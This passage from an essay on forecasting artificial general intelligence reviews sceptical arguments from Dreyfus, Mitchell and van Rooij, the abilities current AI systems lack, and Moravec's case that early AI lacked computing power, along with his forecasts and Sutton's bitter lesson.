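Dreyfus also objected to how AI researchers measured progress. Two of them had defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. Bar-Hillel called this mistake the first-step fallacy. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) describes it as the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum towards AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress.

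Bar-Hillel saw this happen in machine translation. Researchers solved many problems in the first year and thought that a working system was close, but they had solved the easiest ones. Suppose a goal involves 100 problems and researchers solve 90 of them in ten years. If each remaining problem takes ten times as much work as each earlier one, they have done less than half the work (90 units out of 190), and at the same pace they need about another 11 years. If each takes a hundred times as much work, they need about another 111 years.

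Because the first-step fallacy concerns uneven progress, a sceptic could point it out even after an unbroken run of successes. But if difficulty is uneven, extrapolating from failure is risky too, because a problem that has gone unsolved for decades may be solved quickly once someone finds the right approach. Dreyfus himself noted that people did eventually make gold from lead, by working on the atomic nucleus instead of using the alchemists' methods.

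One test of whether a success is a first step or a climb up a tree is whether its method works on other problems. Chess computers beat people mostly by searching through huge numbers of moves, which did little to help machines read or see, despite the hopes of Simon's generation. The training behind language models has proved much more general. The same model can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and newer models have tended to be better at all of these. This makes the comparison with tree-climbing less convincing, but improvement at many tasks could still stop short of AGI.

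### Mitchell's four fallacies

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), combines a version of the historical argument with several arguments about intelligence. Her history begins with the self-driving cars that companies had promised for 2020, then covers the field's earlier cycles of optimism and disappointment. She quotes forecasts by Simon and Minsky, and one by Claude Shannon, who said in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Shannon was more doubtful elsewhere, so this quotation alone is misleading.

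Mitchell uses AI's past failures to show that people keep underestimating how hard AI is, and she attributes this to four fallacies. Each fallacy would still be a mistake even if there were no history of underestimation to explain.

The first is to assume that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, which is the first-step fallacy again. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards more general AI. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks that common sense has always been the unexpected obstacle.

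The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, arises because animals have had about a billion years to evolve the ability to see and move, and people use this ability without noticing how complicated it is. Abstract reasoning feels harder because it evolved recently. Mitchell found the same mistake in a 2016 article by the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

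Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to judge a task's difficulty by how hard it feels to people, but it doesn't tell us which tasks will remain hard for machines. In 1965 Dreyfus considered natural translation impossible for digital computers. By 2021 Mitchell listed it with chess and Go among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. She still counted holding a conversation among the hardest challenges, and language models now do that fluently. Lists of easy and hard tasks partly reflect what machines can do when the lists are written.

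Mitchell's third fallacy concerns what Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". In 1976 he complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", which encouraged everyone, including the researchers, to assume that the program understood something. He suggested naming the part "G0034" instead and then trying to convince people that it understood. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, gives the example of a program that extracts information from text. People naturally say that the program is "reading", and then assume that it does what human readers do.

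Tests can mislead in the same way. By 2021 programs had beaten people on tests named after reading comprehension and language understanding, but Mitchell points out that the tests covered only narrow versions of these skills. Many also let programs find the right answers through statistical shortcuts, such as a word that often appeared alongside a particular answer. This is still a good reason to doubt that a test measures the skill it is named after. The problem matters less when people can check the work directly, for instance by running a program a language model has written.

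The fourth fallacy is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain. Most AI researchers have treated the body as just a source of inputs and a way to carry out decisions. Mitchell cites evidence that the brain systems behind human thought are closely linked to those that control the senses and movement, and that people understand many abstract ideas through physical metaphors. She also doubts a machine could have superhuman intelligence without emotions, social life or common sense, because in people these seem tightly connected to intelligence.

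Mitchell's most direct argument that AGI is hard is that general intelligence may need a body and a social life. If it does, adding computing power to a program that only reads text will not be enough. But the evidence is about human intelligence, and other kinds might work differently. The workshop report warns against assuming that such features are quirks of human design, since any general intelligence might need them to some degree. It would be equally hasty to assume that they are all necessary. Language models have no bodies, yet they can answer many ordinary questions about physical objects. In 2021 Mitchell wrote that no one knew how to give machines the basic knowledge of space, time and causes that infants have. Text seems to contain more of this knowledge than she expected, although a model can answer a question correctly without being able to use the same knowledge in an unfamiliar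 situation.

The other three fallacies mostly weaken arguments for expecting AGI soon. They don't show that it is far away, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Someone who thought in 2021 that GPT-3 was a step towards AGI may have been right even if their reasons were poor.

### Arguments that AGI is intractable or impossible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so some program could in principle reproduce it. But they claim to have proved that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required becomes impractically long as the problem gets larger.

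They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that does slightly better than chance at choosing behaviour a person might show. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s. A program that chose at random would succeed with probability |B_s|/|B|. The engineer's program must succeed with probability at least

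|B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n measures how much information is needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. If 2 out of 10 behaviours are human-like, for instance, chance is 20 percent, and 21 percent could be enough. The engineer doesn't even have to find such a program every time, as long as the chance of finding one is not negligible.

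The proof links this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives sample strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and must determine whether a short, efficient program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. If Dr. Ingenia had a learning method that always worked, one could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running the method on the labelled strings and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Earlier work had shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no such learning method can be practical.

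Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" at best. Their conclusion rests on a proof and does not depend on past failures. If the proof applied to AGI, faster computers would help little.

The main objection is that the proof concerns the wrong data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof requires a method to learn from almost any data a computer could efficiently generate. Computer scientists already knew that no practical method can do this, because some data, such as the output of a cryptographic function, are designed to hide their pattern. Human behaviour is much more regular. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce strings of random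 letters. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well even if it failed on encrypted data.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things machines already do. The mathematics stays the same if one replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The proof would then show that no practical method can learn to label these photographs, but neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would even show that a machine could not learn to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey.

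Van Rooij and colleagues might reply that they made the engineer's task easier by providing perfect data, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that they also made it harder by requiring the method to cope with data that have nothing to do with people. To repair the proof, they would need to describe human behaviour in precise mathematical terms and show that it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for how some methods suit some data especially well, as certain neural networks suit images. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claim to have proved that AGI is infeasible, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it is feasible.

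*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because it would require a model of systems that mathematics cannot adequately describe. The essay considers the objection that brains are physical and computers can simulate physical systems, so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does. Supporters of this objection also cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate a wide range of mathematical functions.

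These theorems show that a suitable network exists, but not that anyone could find it with a realistic amount of data and time, so they are a weak basis for expecting AGI soon. The problem with the impossibility argument is that engineers may not need a mathematical model of the mind to match what it does. Nobody wrote equations for how people understand sentences before training language models to translate them. To show that AGI is impossible, someone would have to explain why training without such a model must fail for the remaining abilities.

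### Abilities that current systems lack

Sceptics today most often make a more modest case. They list abilities that AGI would need and language models lack, usually including continual learning, data efficiency, reliability, planning and physical skill. Some add that language models have brought no progress on the underlying research problems, and that reaching AGI will take as long as solving them all.

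Many who argue this way explicitly reject extrapolation. Some cite the physicist David Deutsch, who has argued that extending a trend without a theory of what causes it is like believing in magic. His objection applies to trends of failure as much as to trends of success. A list of missing abilities shows that AGI has not arrived, but it can't show by itself that AGI is far away. To show that, a sceptic needs to explain why present methods cannot supply an ability, or estimate from AI's past record how long such problems usually take to solve.

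Continual learning is the clearest gap. A language model's connection strengths usually stop changing after training. A new employee gets better at a job over several months, but a model begins each task with only what it learned in training and the text it receives. Developers partly make up for this by letting models save notes and search earlier work. Sceptics reply that reading notes about playing the violin is not the same as learning to play it. As of late 2026, they still describe the usual systems accurately, but it is unclear how many jobs need more than good notes and frequent model updates.

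The claims about data efficiency have held up less well. Sceptics used to say that a neural network needed hundreds or thousands of examples to learn a new concept. AlphaStar, a program that learned the video game StarCraft II, trained on 971,000 games played by people before it practised against itself. If a game lasts ten minutes, that is more than 18 years of continuous play. But modern language models can often learn a new task from a few examples, or from a description alone. Sceptics answer that the models can do this only because they have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

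Yann LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in more information through the eyes than the largest language models get from text, and that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. If he is right, children are less efficient learners than they seem, because they too learn from an enormous amount of data. However, much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and children who are born blind still learn to speak and reason. The comparison supports LeCun's view that models should learn from video, but doesn't show that video is necessary.

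Learning from video is harder than learning from text. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next word, but the number of possible next images is far too large to list. LeCun thinks a system should instead predict the important features of what will happen, such as whether a car will stop at a red light, and ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. He believes people plan this way, imagining the results of their actions at several levels of detail. For example, someone who wants a sandwich first decides to get some bread, then walks to the kitchen, and only then thinks about stepping over a cat in the way.

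Language models have made some progress on planning. AI agents, which are models that can use tools and respond to the results, now complete programming jobs that take skilled people hours. They have to divide the job into parts, test each one and change the plan when something fails. Sceptics can fairly reply that software is an unusually favourable setting, because everything is in text, tests give quick feedback and most mistakes are easy to undo. Success there is weaker evidence that agents could run a company or a kitchen.

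LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to be unreliable because they write one word, or part of a word, at a time. Suppose each word independently has a probability e of making the answer irretrievably wrong. An answer of n words is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 words has less than a 1 percent chance.

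The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions no longer fit. Models trained to reason step by step often notice and correct their errors, so a wrong word need not ruin the answer. They also tend to do better on hard problems when they write out more of their reasoning, whereas the formula implies they should do worse. Reliability is still a serious problem, because models make confident mistakes that people have to find. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models turned out to have little economic value, the most likely reason would be unreliability, though he didn't expect that outcome. He compared them with his self-driving car, which seemed able to do everything but was still far from dependable. The reliability a system needs also depends on its task, and one that is right 99 percent of the time may be good enough to draft an email but far too dangerous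 to drive a car.

The psychologist Gary Marcus traces AI's unreliability to how neural networks generalise. In the 1990s he trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks failed to copy odd numbers because no training example had a 1 in the last place. A person would probably have seen that the rule was to copy every digit. Marcus concluded that networks learn the patterns in their examples but not general rules, and that AI needs to combine networks with programs that manipulate symbols.

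Large language models have overcome this particular failure and copy numbers easily. Marcus replies that enormous training sets cover far more cases, which makes the same weakness harder to find but doesn't remove it. The evidence since then partly supports both sides. Models now solve many problems that they could not have memorised, but they can still fail on odd variations of familiar ones. Many systems also write and run ordinary computer code when they need exact answers. In 2025 Marcus claimed this as support for his view that neural networks need help from symbols, but such systems are still mostly neural networks, and the networks themselves write the code.

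Moravec's paradox has held up best for physical skills. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so Mitchell's opening example is out of date, though they came later than the companies promised and still operate only in certain areas. Robots can dance and sort parcels, but nobody has shown one that can do ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home as dependably as a person. AGI is about cognitive tasks, so a system could qualify without being able to fold a shirt. The gap in physical skill counts against AGI only if some of those tasks require the kind of understanding that people get from having a body, which is the issue in Mitchell's fourth fallacy.

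## The case that early AI lacked computing power

Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI had "marked time" for thirty of the previous fifty years because the computers that ran AI programs hardly got any faster. In the 1990s, many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of building fully intelligent machines within a few decades. They found a few centuries more believable, because half a century of work had produced computers that barely matched insects. Moravec thought they had misread the record by assuming that AI had been creeping forward the whole time.

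If he was right, the failures between 1960 and 1990 are narrower evidence than they seem, because researchers kept using computers of roughly the same power rather than much better ones each decade. Their results show little about what programs could do on a computer a million times faster.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). By his account, general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. The table lists the machines he had in mind.

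| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Approximate cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a supercomputer of the 1990s | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | DEC PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | DEC PDP-10 | $500,000 | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | DEC VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
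| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Computers improved enormously over these decades, but AI laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, mainly because they lacked money. In the 1950s AI had only a few centres, and they used the largest computers of the day because governments hoped for military and commercial benefits. The first programs were unimpressive. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States kept funding AI in case it suddenly succeeded, but only enough for medium-sized machines. Military funding fell sharply around the end of the Vietnam war, and laboratories spent most of the 1970s on ageing equipment. Stanford's 1.5-MIPS computer was a gift from its manufacturer. Funding improved in the 1980s, but many more groups had to share it. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) points out that weapons laboratories had started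 with similar computers but kept replacing them with new supercomputers.

Belief played a smaller part. Moravec recalled that McCarthy and others taught generations of students that AI did not need more computing power.

By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer was so cheap that laboratories began buying faster machines instead of cheaper ones. The computing power available to each program then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs that recognised speech, read printed text and steered vehicles across country appeared in the same years. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

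Moravec gave this explanation before AI had begun to recover. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay first written in 1976, Moravec (1978) estimated that AI's computers were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match people at tasks such as seeing. He said that the early researchers had also worried about this, but that the field had since hidden the problem, partly because admitting it might cost AI its funding.

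He was then programming a vehicle to navigate around obstacles using a television camera. The computer needed several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures, which took hours, to tell whether a change to the program had helped. He couldn't test ideas that would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, although he was almost certain that some of them would have improved it.

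Moravec's case is most convincing where it explains how slow computers could lead to a shortage of ideas. Even a clever researcher learns slowly when they can run only a few experiments a week. Moravec compared AI to flight. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote, and engineers learn aerodynamics faster once they have a bad aeroplane to experiment with. If AI lacked good ideas in the 1970s, as some researchers said, weak computers may have been one of the reasons.

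The flat line at 1 MIPS is a simplification. Several people shared each large computer in the 1970s, and Moravec estimated in 1978 that sharing left each of them about a tenth of its power. A researcher with a workstation in the late 1980s had a whole 1-MIPS machine, so power per person probably rose about tenfold. Most AI programs were written in Lisp, which made complicated programs easier to write but slower to run. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson 1984) describes special Lisp machines, first released in 1978, that had less raw power than a large shared computer but ran AI programs faster. These gains were tiny compared with a hundred-thousandfold gain.

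### Chess as the test case

If slow computers were holding AI back, any part of AI that had fast ones should have done better. Moravec's main example was chess. Chess computers brought their makers free publicity, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all provided machines or money. Some programs ran on supercomputers that manufacturers were testing before shipping them to weapons laboratories.

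In 1958 a chess program on an IBM 704 "played atrociously". In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times faster than those earlier chess programs had used. Twenty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec gave some credit to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better ways of scoring positions. But he thought the most important change was a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

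Faster computers made chess programs stronger because programmers knew from the start that a program plays better when it looks further ahead. In 1966, nobody knew what else a machine translation program should calculate, so a faster computer would have produced the same bad translations sooner. Moravec mentioned two other fields with access to the largest computers, oil exploration and the analysis of spy satellite images. These would have been a better test than chess, since neither is a game, but their results were mostly secret.

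His own field of computer vision is closer to everyday intelligence. He reported that 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a rough three-dimensional sense of its surroundings.

More computing power also changed the kind of program people wrote. When common computers reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs learned unfamiliar typefaces from examples, and the best ones learned everything that way. The added speed made learning practical for problems with too many details for a programmer to specify.

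### How much computing power a brain has

Moravec estimated how much more power AI would need by comparing computers with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs did some of the same work. About a million nerve fibres leave each retina, and each one reports whether there is an edge or a movement in a small part of the image, about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

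1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If other brain tissue does as much computation for its size as the retina does, matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS. The computers in AI laboratories in 1998 ran at 500 MIPS, which was 200,000 times too slow.

Moravec thought Deep Blue supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were evenly matched.

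This check is weak because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If a brain's computing power were equivalent to 10 billion MIPS, the match would imply that he used one part in 3,000 of that power, which would sound plausible too.

In a comment on the paper, published in the same journal, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that a thin, highly specialised layer of tissue was a good guide to the rest of the brain. He suggested comparing numbers of neurons instead of volumes. The brain has perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too small, but multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by these ratios gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, so by this method the estimate was too large, not too small. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on the connections between groups of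 neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was 10 billion MIPS.

Moravec answered that volume was the better measure, because evolution can use one large neuron or two small ones for the same job with about the same resources. He accepted that the retina might do either more or less work for its size than other tissue.

The estimates ranged from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, but exponential growth reduces the effect of such errors on the predicted date. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec believed it was doing in the late 1990s, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. If it doubles every two years, the same error moves the date by about 13 years. Later forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra in 2020, also started from the brain's computing power. A larger uncertainty is whether AI will arrive once the hardware is available, which we can't determine by studying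 the retina.

### Which computers set the pace

The economist Robin Hanson wrote that Moravec's paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI. But in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one available to any AI researcher. If the typical computer mattered, he argued, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If the fastest one mattered, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a fast computer before 1990, but Hanson thought some had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

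Moravec replied that a few laboratories had received Connection Machines but hardly used them. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the ordinary workstation on his desk gave him 20. Other attempts to build cheap special-purpose computers for AI had taken about five years to produce usable machines, and by then general-purpose computers were as fast and cost less. He said that all the money spent on AI over several decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer.

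Moravec agreed that concentrating resources would have had some effect. Giving all the computers to 1 percent of the laboratories would have made each one 100 times better equipped, an advantage of about seven years. But he thought the political reaction would have cut the field's funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that with a tenth of the money and a hundredth of the researchers, each remaining researcher would still have had ten times as much computing power, so by Moravec's logic AI would still have advanced faster.

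Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, and made a simple model to show how researchers and computers trade off. In the model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a computer that runs at 100 MIPS in year 1. The cost of computing halves every year, and AI needs 100 million MIPS, which is a million times more, or about 20 doublings. With 1,000 researchers, the hardware is ready in year 20. If funders fire some researchers and divide the computer budgets of those fired among the rest, it is ready sooner.

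| Researchers | Computing power each has in year 1 | Year in which each has 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 MIPS | 20 |
| 500 | 200 MIPS | 19 |
| 125 | 800 MIPS | 17 |
| 10 | 10,000 MIPS | 14 |

The model leaves the fired researchers' salaries unspent, but spending those on computers as well would bring the last date forward by only about another year. Firing 99 percent of the field gains only six years, and the remaining ten people have to make every discovery that 1,000 would otherwise have made, in less time. Moravec did not believe they could, because discoveries depend partly on luck, which he said depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

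By making this point, he gave up part of his original claim. His dates are for when the hardware will be ready, and AI arrives then only if researchers have finished their work. The model assumes, without justification, that 1,000 researchers would finish within 20 years. Hanson replied that a complete model would include how many trials AI requires, what each one costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and computers. He added that if adding workers never reduced their efficiency, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. That plan is absurd because researchers need time to build on each other's results. Some of the work therefore has to happen before the hardware arrives, and faster machines would not shorten it much.

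### Speed or knowledge

Hanson also objected to how Moravec had chosen his evidence. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, speech recognition and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected slow computers to limit their progress. They chose problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge to be encoded. If they were right, faster computers would not have helped them much.

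Their choice reflected the field's turn from search to knowledge in the 1970s. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, a paper from that decade, describes this turn as a shift away from a "power-based strategy".

Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce intelligence from conscious thought alone. He said that most of what people know how to do is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the collection of that knowledge. Moravec never quite answered the question. He said that evolution had produced intelligence through at most about 10^18 experiments, so engineers could do it by trial and error too. He hoped that a large commercial robot industry would gather the data.

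Language models have since settled part of this disagreement. Training them to extract knowledge from text took far more computing power than any AI laboratory had in 1990. For knowledge of this kind, Moravec was right that researchers who encoded knowledge by hand underestimated the value of computing speed. But language models also needed a vast supply of digital text, which people produced over decades for other reasons. A researcher in 1975 with a computer from the 2020s would have had very little digital text to train a model on.

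### Old programs on cheaper machines

The expert-system boom of the 1980s can look like evidence for either side. As Minsky and Schank complained in 1984, its products mostly ran twenty-year-old techniques on cheaper computers. Johnson, who reported on that year's main AI conference, also found many of the theories behind the expert systems on show to be well over a decade old. He mentions a rule of thumb that an idea takes about ten years to get from laboratory to market, so some of the delay was normal.

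A supporter of the computing-power argument can say that good ideas could not be put to use until hardware improved, and a sceptic can say that the field had produced few new ideas in twenty years. Moravec's figures suggest a third reading, because the typical AI computer of the 1980s was much cheaper than its predecessors but hardly any faster. Lower prices let many more companies run existing kinds of program, but they did not make the programs much more intelligent, as Minsky and Schank complained.

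Few leaders of the field at the time thought faster computers were the answer. McCarthy told Johnson that AI might lack only "one Einstein", though he thought it more likely to resemble genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a panel on a possible AI winter, records similar opinions. Schank told the audience that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it in ten years, but he had not. He now thought even fifty might not be enough, because he kept discovering new reasons the problems were hard. Another panellist, B. Chandrasekaran, criticised the idea that existing systems needed only more rules and more speed.

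These statements are useful evidence because the speakers knew the work well and had no obvious motive to prefer one explanation over the other. But they had spent their careers on machines of about 1 MIPS, and none of them had seen what happens when a learning program gets a million times more computing power. Their testimony shows that faster computers would not have rescued the methods they were using, but it is much weaker evidence about methods that needed more computing power than anyone had at the time.

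### The Fifth Generation as a counterexample

Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish researcher who commented on Moravec's paper alongside Hanson, was surprised by so much emphasis on speed. He pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose organisers had promised machines that could make enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, and wrote that "not much came out of it". Johnson put the project's cost at half a billion dollars. The archived encyclopaedia article *AI winter* lists the "quiet disappearance" of its original goals among the setbacks of the 1990s.

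Duch thought that AI needed speed, but also common sense, ways to represent complicated knowledge, and perhaps a body. He considered chess relatively simple because a program could rely on search. Go was harder, he said, and everyday thinking was harder still.

Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, but he estimated that AI's computers had been up to a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. On this view, the Fifth Generation project failed because its machines, though fast for their time, were still far too slow.

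His answer makes the computing-power argument very hard to refute, because until computers reach 100 million MIPS, anyone can blame any failure on weak hardware. It also fits badly with his claim that AI tends to improve at the same pace as its computers, which implies that a large increase in speed should bring a visible improvement even if the computers are still less powerful than a brain. The Fifth Generation didn't show such an improvement, most likely because its designers used the extra speed to apply logical rules faster, and the rules were the weak part. Some methods improve greatly with more computing power and others hardly at all. Anyone who blames early AI's failures on its computers therefore has to show that the methods of the time, or methods that researchers would soon have found, would have improved with more computing power.

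### How Moravec's forecasts turned out

Moravec made several predictions that people can now check, and the earliest was too optimistic. In 1978 he expected that in about ten years a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s, or roughly a million MIPS, which he then thought enough to match a person. By his later figures, a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars could do only a few million MIPS in 1998, so a million dollars still bought much less than he had forecast for the late 1980s. By then he had also raised his estimate of the computing power AI needed by a factor of about a hundred.

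Moravec's 1998 forecast for hardware was much better, and few technological forecasts made 27 years ahead come as close. He expected computers with 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, to arrive in the 2020s at a price of about $1,000. In 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090 graphics processor for $1,999, which is close to $1,000 in 1998 money. It can do about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The comparison is generous, because a graphics processor reaches this speed only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once, and an ordinary processor is far slower. Moravec also thought matching a brain would take 100 million megabytes of memory, and the card has about 32,000.

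His prediction about the kind of hardware was less accurate. He expected general-purpose computers to keep overtaking specialised ones, as they had in his own laboratory. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on the paper, doubted that this would always hold. Clemmensen proposed adding reprogrammable chips to an ordinary desktop computer and guessed that under $6,000 of them would match Deep Blue. AI developers eventually chose chips first designed for video games instead, but he was right that specialised hardware could outperform general-purpose computers.

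Moravec's forecast about robots tests the computing-power argument most directly. In 1998 he expected robots to match a lizard's ability to see and move by 2010. In 2000 he wrote that "universal robots" with 5,000 MIPS, which owners could program for almost any simple chore, might exist by 2010. Computers reached that speed early. He put high-end personal computers at 1,000 MIPS in 2000, and at his rate of one doubling a year they would have passed 5,000 by 2003. He correctly predicted small vacuum cleaners that learn their way around a home and empty themselves at a docking station, but in 2010 nobody could buy a robot that did most simple chores, and nobody can today.

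Robot builders have since had thousands of times more computing power than Moravec estimated for a lizard, though his supporters can say that estimate may have been too low. His own experience suggests that reliability was another obstacle. Customers in the 1990s sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs. They wanted at least six months without a serious mistake. He expected faster computers to solve this by making better maps possible. In practice, engineers also had to find and fix a long series of rare failures, which takes time however fast the computer is.

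AI also did not pass through the stages in the order he expected. His plan followed evolution, with lizardlike robots first, then robots as capable as mice and monkeys, and only then machines that reason like people. Computers learned to hold conversations and write software while robots still struggled to tidy a room. This counts against the claim that progress depends mainly on computing power, since the tasks he thought needed the least power have turned out to be among the last to be solved.

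Moravec was most clearly wrong about whether anyone would spend heavily on AI. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he thought nobody would use one for AI. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for much less. David Villa, another commentator, replied that success would prove it could be done, and that spending a little more might produce a machine that was better than people and could help to improve itself. Moravec answered that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that no one with that much money saw enough need for it.

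Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computers for AI because one trained model can do the work of many people. A developer can train it once, copy it and sell its services to millions of customers. Moravec knew of this advantage. The same paper describes how big factory computers, perhaps supercomputers, could train programs that the manufacturer would then copy into huge numbers of robots. But he did not apply the point to his own question about the $20 million machine.

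The mistake matters for forecasting. Moravec assumed that the computing power available to AI researchers would grow only as fast as prices fell. Once investors believed that AI would be profitable, it grew much faster. Between 1960 and 1990, by contrast, prices fell but the power of AI's computers did not increase. In both periods, the amount of compute that AI received depended on what funders expected from it as well as on the hardware industry.

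### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known recent version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He claimed that the main lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods which make use of growing computing power are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. By such methods he meant search and learning.

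Sutton saw the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but eventually the program stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. A simpler method that uses more computing power then overtakes it. In chess, researchers who had tried to capture how strong players think were dismayed when Deep Blue won mainly by searching. Sutton called the lesson bitter because people who have spent years on their own insights don't like to see them lose to brute force.

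Moravec blamed AI's slow start on a lack of computing power. Sutton thought that researchers had also put their effort into methods that would not benefit from more computing power. Sutton's explanation fits the Fifth Generation project better, because a machine for applying hand-written rules depends on the kind of human knowledge that he expected to stop producing progress.

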